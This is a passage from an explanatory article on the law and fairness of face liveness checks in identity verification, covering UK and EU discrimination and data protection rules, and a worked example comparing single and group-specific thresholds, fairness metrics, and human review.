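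Claimants don't have to explain why their group does worse, as Britain's Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), which the 2022 Employment Tribunals judgment quotes. This helps when nobody outside the company can inspect the software. But claimants still have to prove the disadvantage, and the company holds the pass rates. Manjang's lawyers asked Uber for these, along with the ethnic make-up of its reviewers and details of their training. His barrister called the reply "at best selective".

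Disabled people have a more direct route in Britain, because service providers must make reasonable adjustments for them and plan for these in advance. In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has since June 2025 required consumer banks' identification methods to be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". A bank whose liveness check accepts only a blink would struggle to meet either duty. Neither duty helps people who are rejected because a poor camera captures their dark skin badly.

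The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the company must let the person get human intervention and contest the result. Refusing somebody a bank account would probably count, whichever step caused it. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept the right to human intervention. The person who answered Manjang could not see the photos, which made human intervention less useful to him.

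Some legal duties cover face matching but perhaps not liveness checks. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". That includes data used for face matching, but arguably not data used only to decide whether a face is real. The EU's AI Act treats some biometric systems as high-risk, but exempts those whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Most selfie-and-passport checks are therefore likely to be exempt from the testing duties for high-risk systems.

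### Separate thresholds for each group

If a check rejects one group more often, an operator could give that group a lower threshold, as Ndibwile and colleagues did for ethnicity. The table shows the effect in the invented example from earlier, where live people have an average score of 3 in group A and 2.5 in group B, and fakes average 0.

| | One threshold of 1.5 | 1.5 for A, 1.0 for B | One threshold of 1.0 |
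|---|---|---|---|
| Live people in A rejected | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Live people in B rejected | 15.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Fakes of people in A accepted | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Fakes of people in B accepted | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Largest gap in rejections | 9.2 points | 0 | 4.4 points |
| B's rejection rate divided by A's | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.978 |

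The best argument for separate thresholds is that a single threshold only looks neutral, because the same score means different things in the two groups. A score of 1.3 is about twice as common among live people in B as in A, so it is weaker evidence of a fake when it comes from B.

The lower threshold gives B's members less protection, because it raises the share of fakes impersonating them that get through from 6.7 to 15.9 percent. A woman in group B is then less likely to be locked out of her own account but more likely to have a thief open one in her name. Which risk she would prefer depends on the service, and the operator would make that choice for her.

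The operator also has to ask or guess who belongs to B, as with Ndibwile's check. If software guesses correctly 90 percent of the time, the check rejects 7.6 percent of B instead of 6.7 percent, and it mistakenly gives some people in A the lower threshold. Collecting the information is also a problem because the GDPR gives special protection to data on race.

In Britain, separate thresholds by race would probably be unlawful. A live person in group A who is rejected with a score of 1.3 would have passed as a member of group B, so the operator has treated them less favourably because of race. That is direct discrimination, which the law does not allow operators to justify when it is based on race. The law does let organisations treat disabled people more favourably, so a bank could offer a more lenient movement test to people with facial paralysis.

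The fairest policy differs across the last three rows of the table. Moving everyone to a threshold of 1.0 more than halves the gap in rejections between the two groups, but raises the ratio from 2.4 to 2.9. NIST's 25 percent rule also uses a ratio. If it covered liveness, the 1.0 threshold would break it by more than the single threshold of 1.5 would, despite rejecting fewer people in both groups.

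The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which *Fairness in Biometrics* proposed for matching, combines the gaps in the two kinds of error. Adapted to liveness, it is:

FDR = 1 − (α × largest gap in accepted fakes + (1 − α) × largest gap in rejected live people)

The gaps are fractions, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means no gaps. With the table's α of 0.5, the first two policies get the same score, because the first has a 9.2-point gap in rejections and the second has a 9.2-point gap in accepted fakes. With an α of 0.9, which puts most of the weight on fakes, the first scores 0.991 and the second 0.917. With an α of 0.1, the scores swap. The weight therefore determines which policy looks fairer, and a vendor that publishes only the combined score doesn't disclose it.

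The FDR also barely reflects differences between groups when errors are rare. If a check rejects 0.1 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, and accepts the same share of fakes in both, its FDR is 0.996 although the second group fails ten times as often. Like the ABF score described earlier, the FDR measures only gaps between groups, so the third policy scores best while accepting the most fakes.

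An operator can get much of the benefit of separate thresholds without knowing anyone's group. Suppose it accepts scores above 1.5, rejects those below 1.0 and refers everyone in between to a human reviewer, who might ask for a new picture or make a video call. If reviewers accept 95 percent of the live people and 10 percent of the fakes they see, the check rejects 2.5 percent of live people in group A and 7.1 percent in group B, and accepts 7.6 percent of fakes. That is nearly as good for B as a separate threshold and better for A, and the share of fakes accepted is less than one percentage point higher than under the original threshold. With equal numbers from each group, reviewers would see about 68 of every 1,000 live applicants. These results depend on reviewers catching 90 percent of the fakes that the software could not clearly classify, which will get harder as fakes improve.
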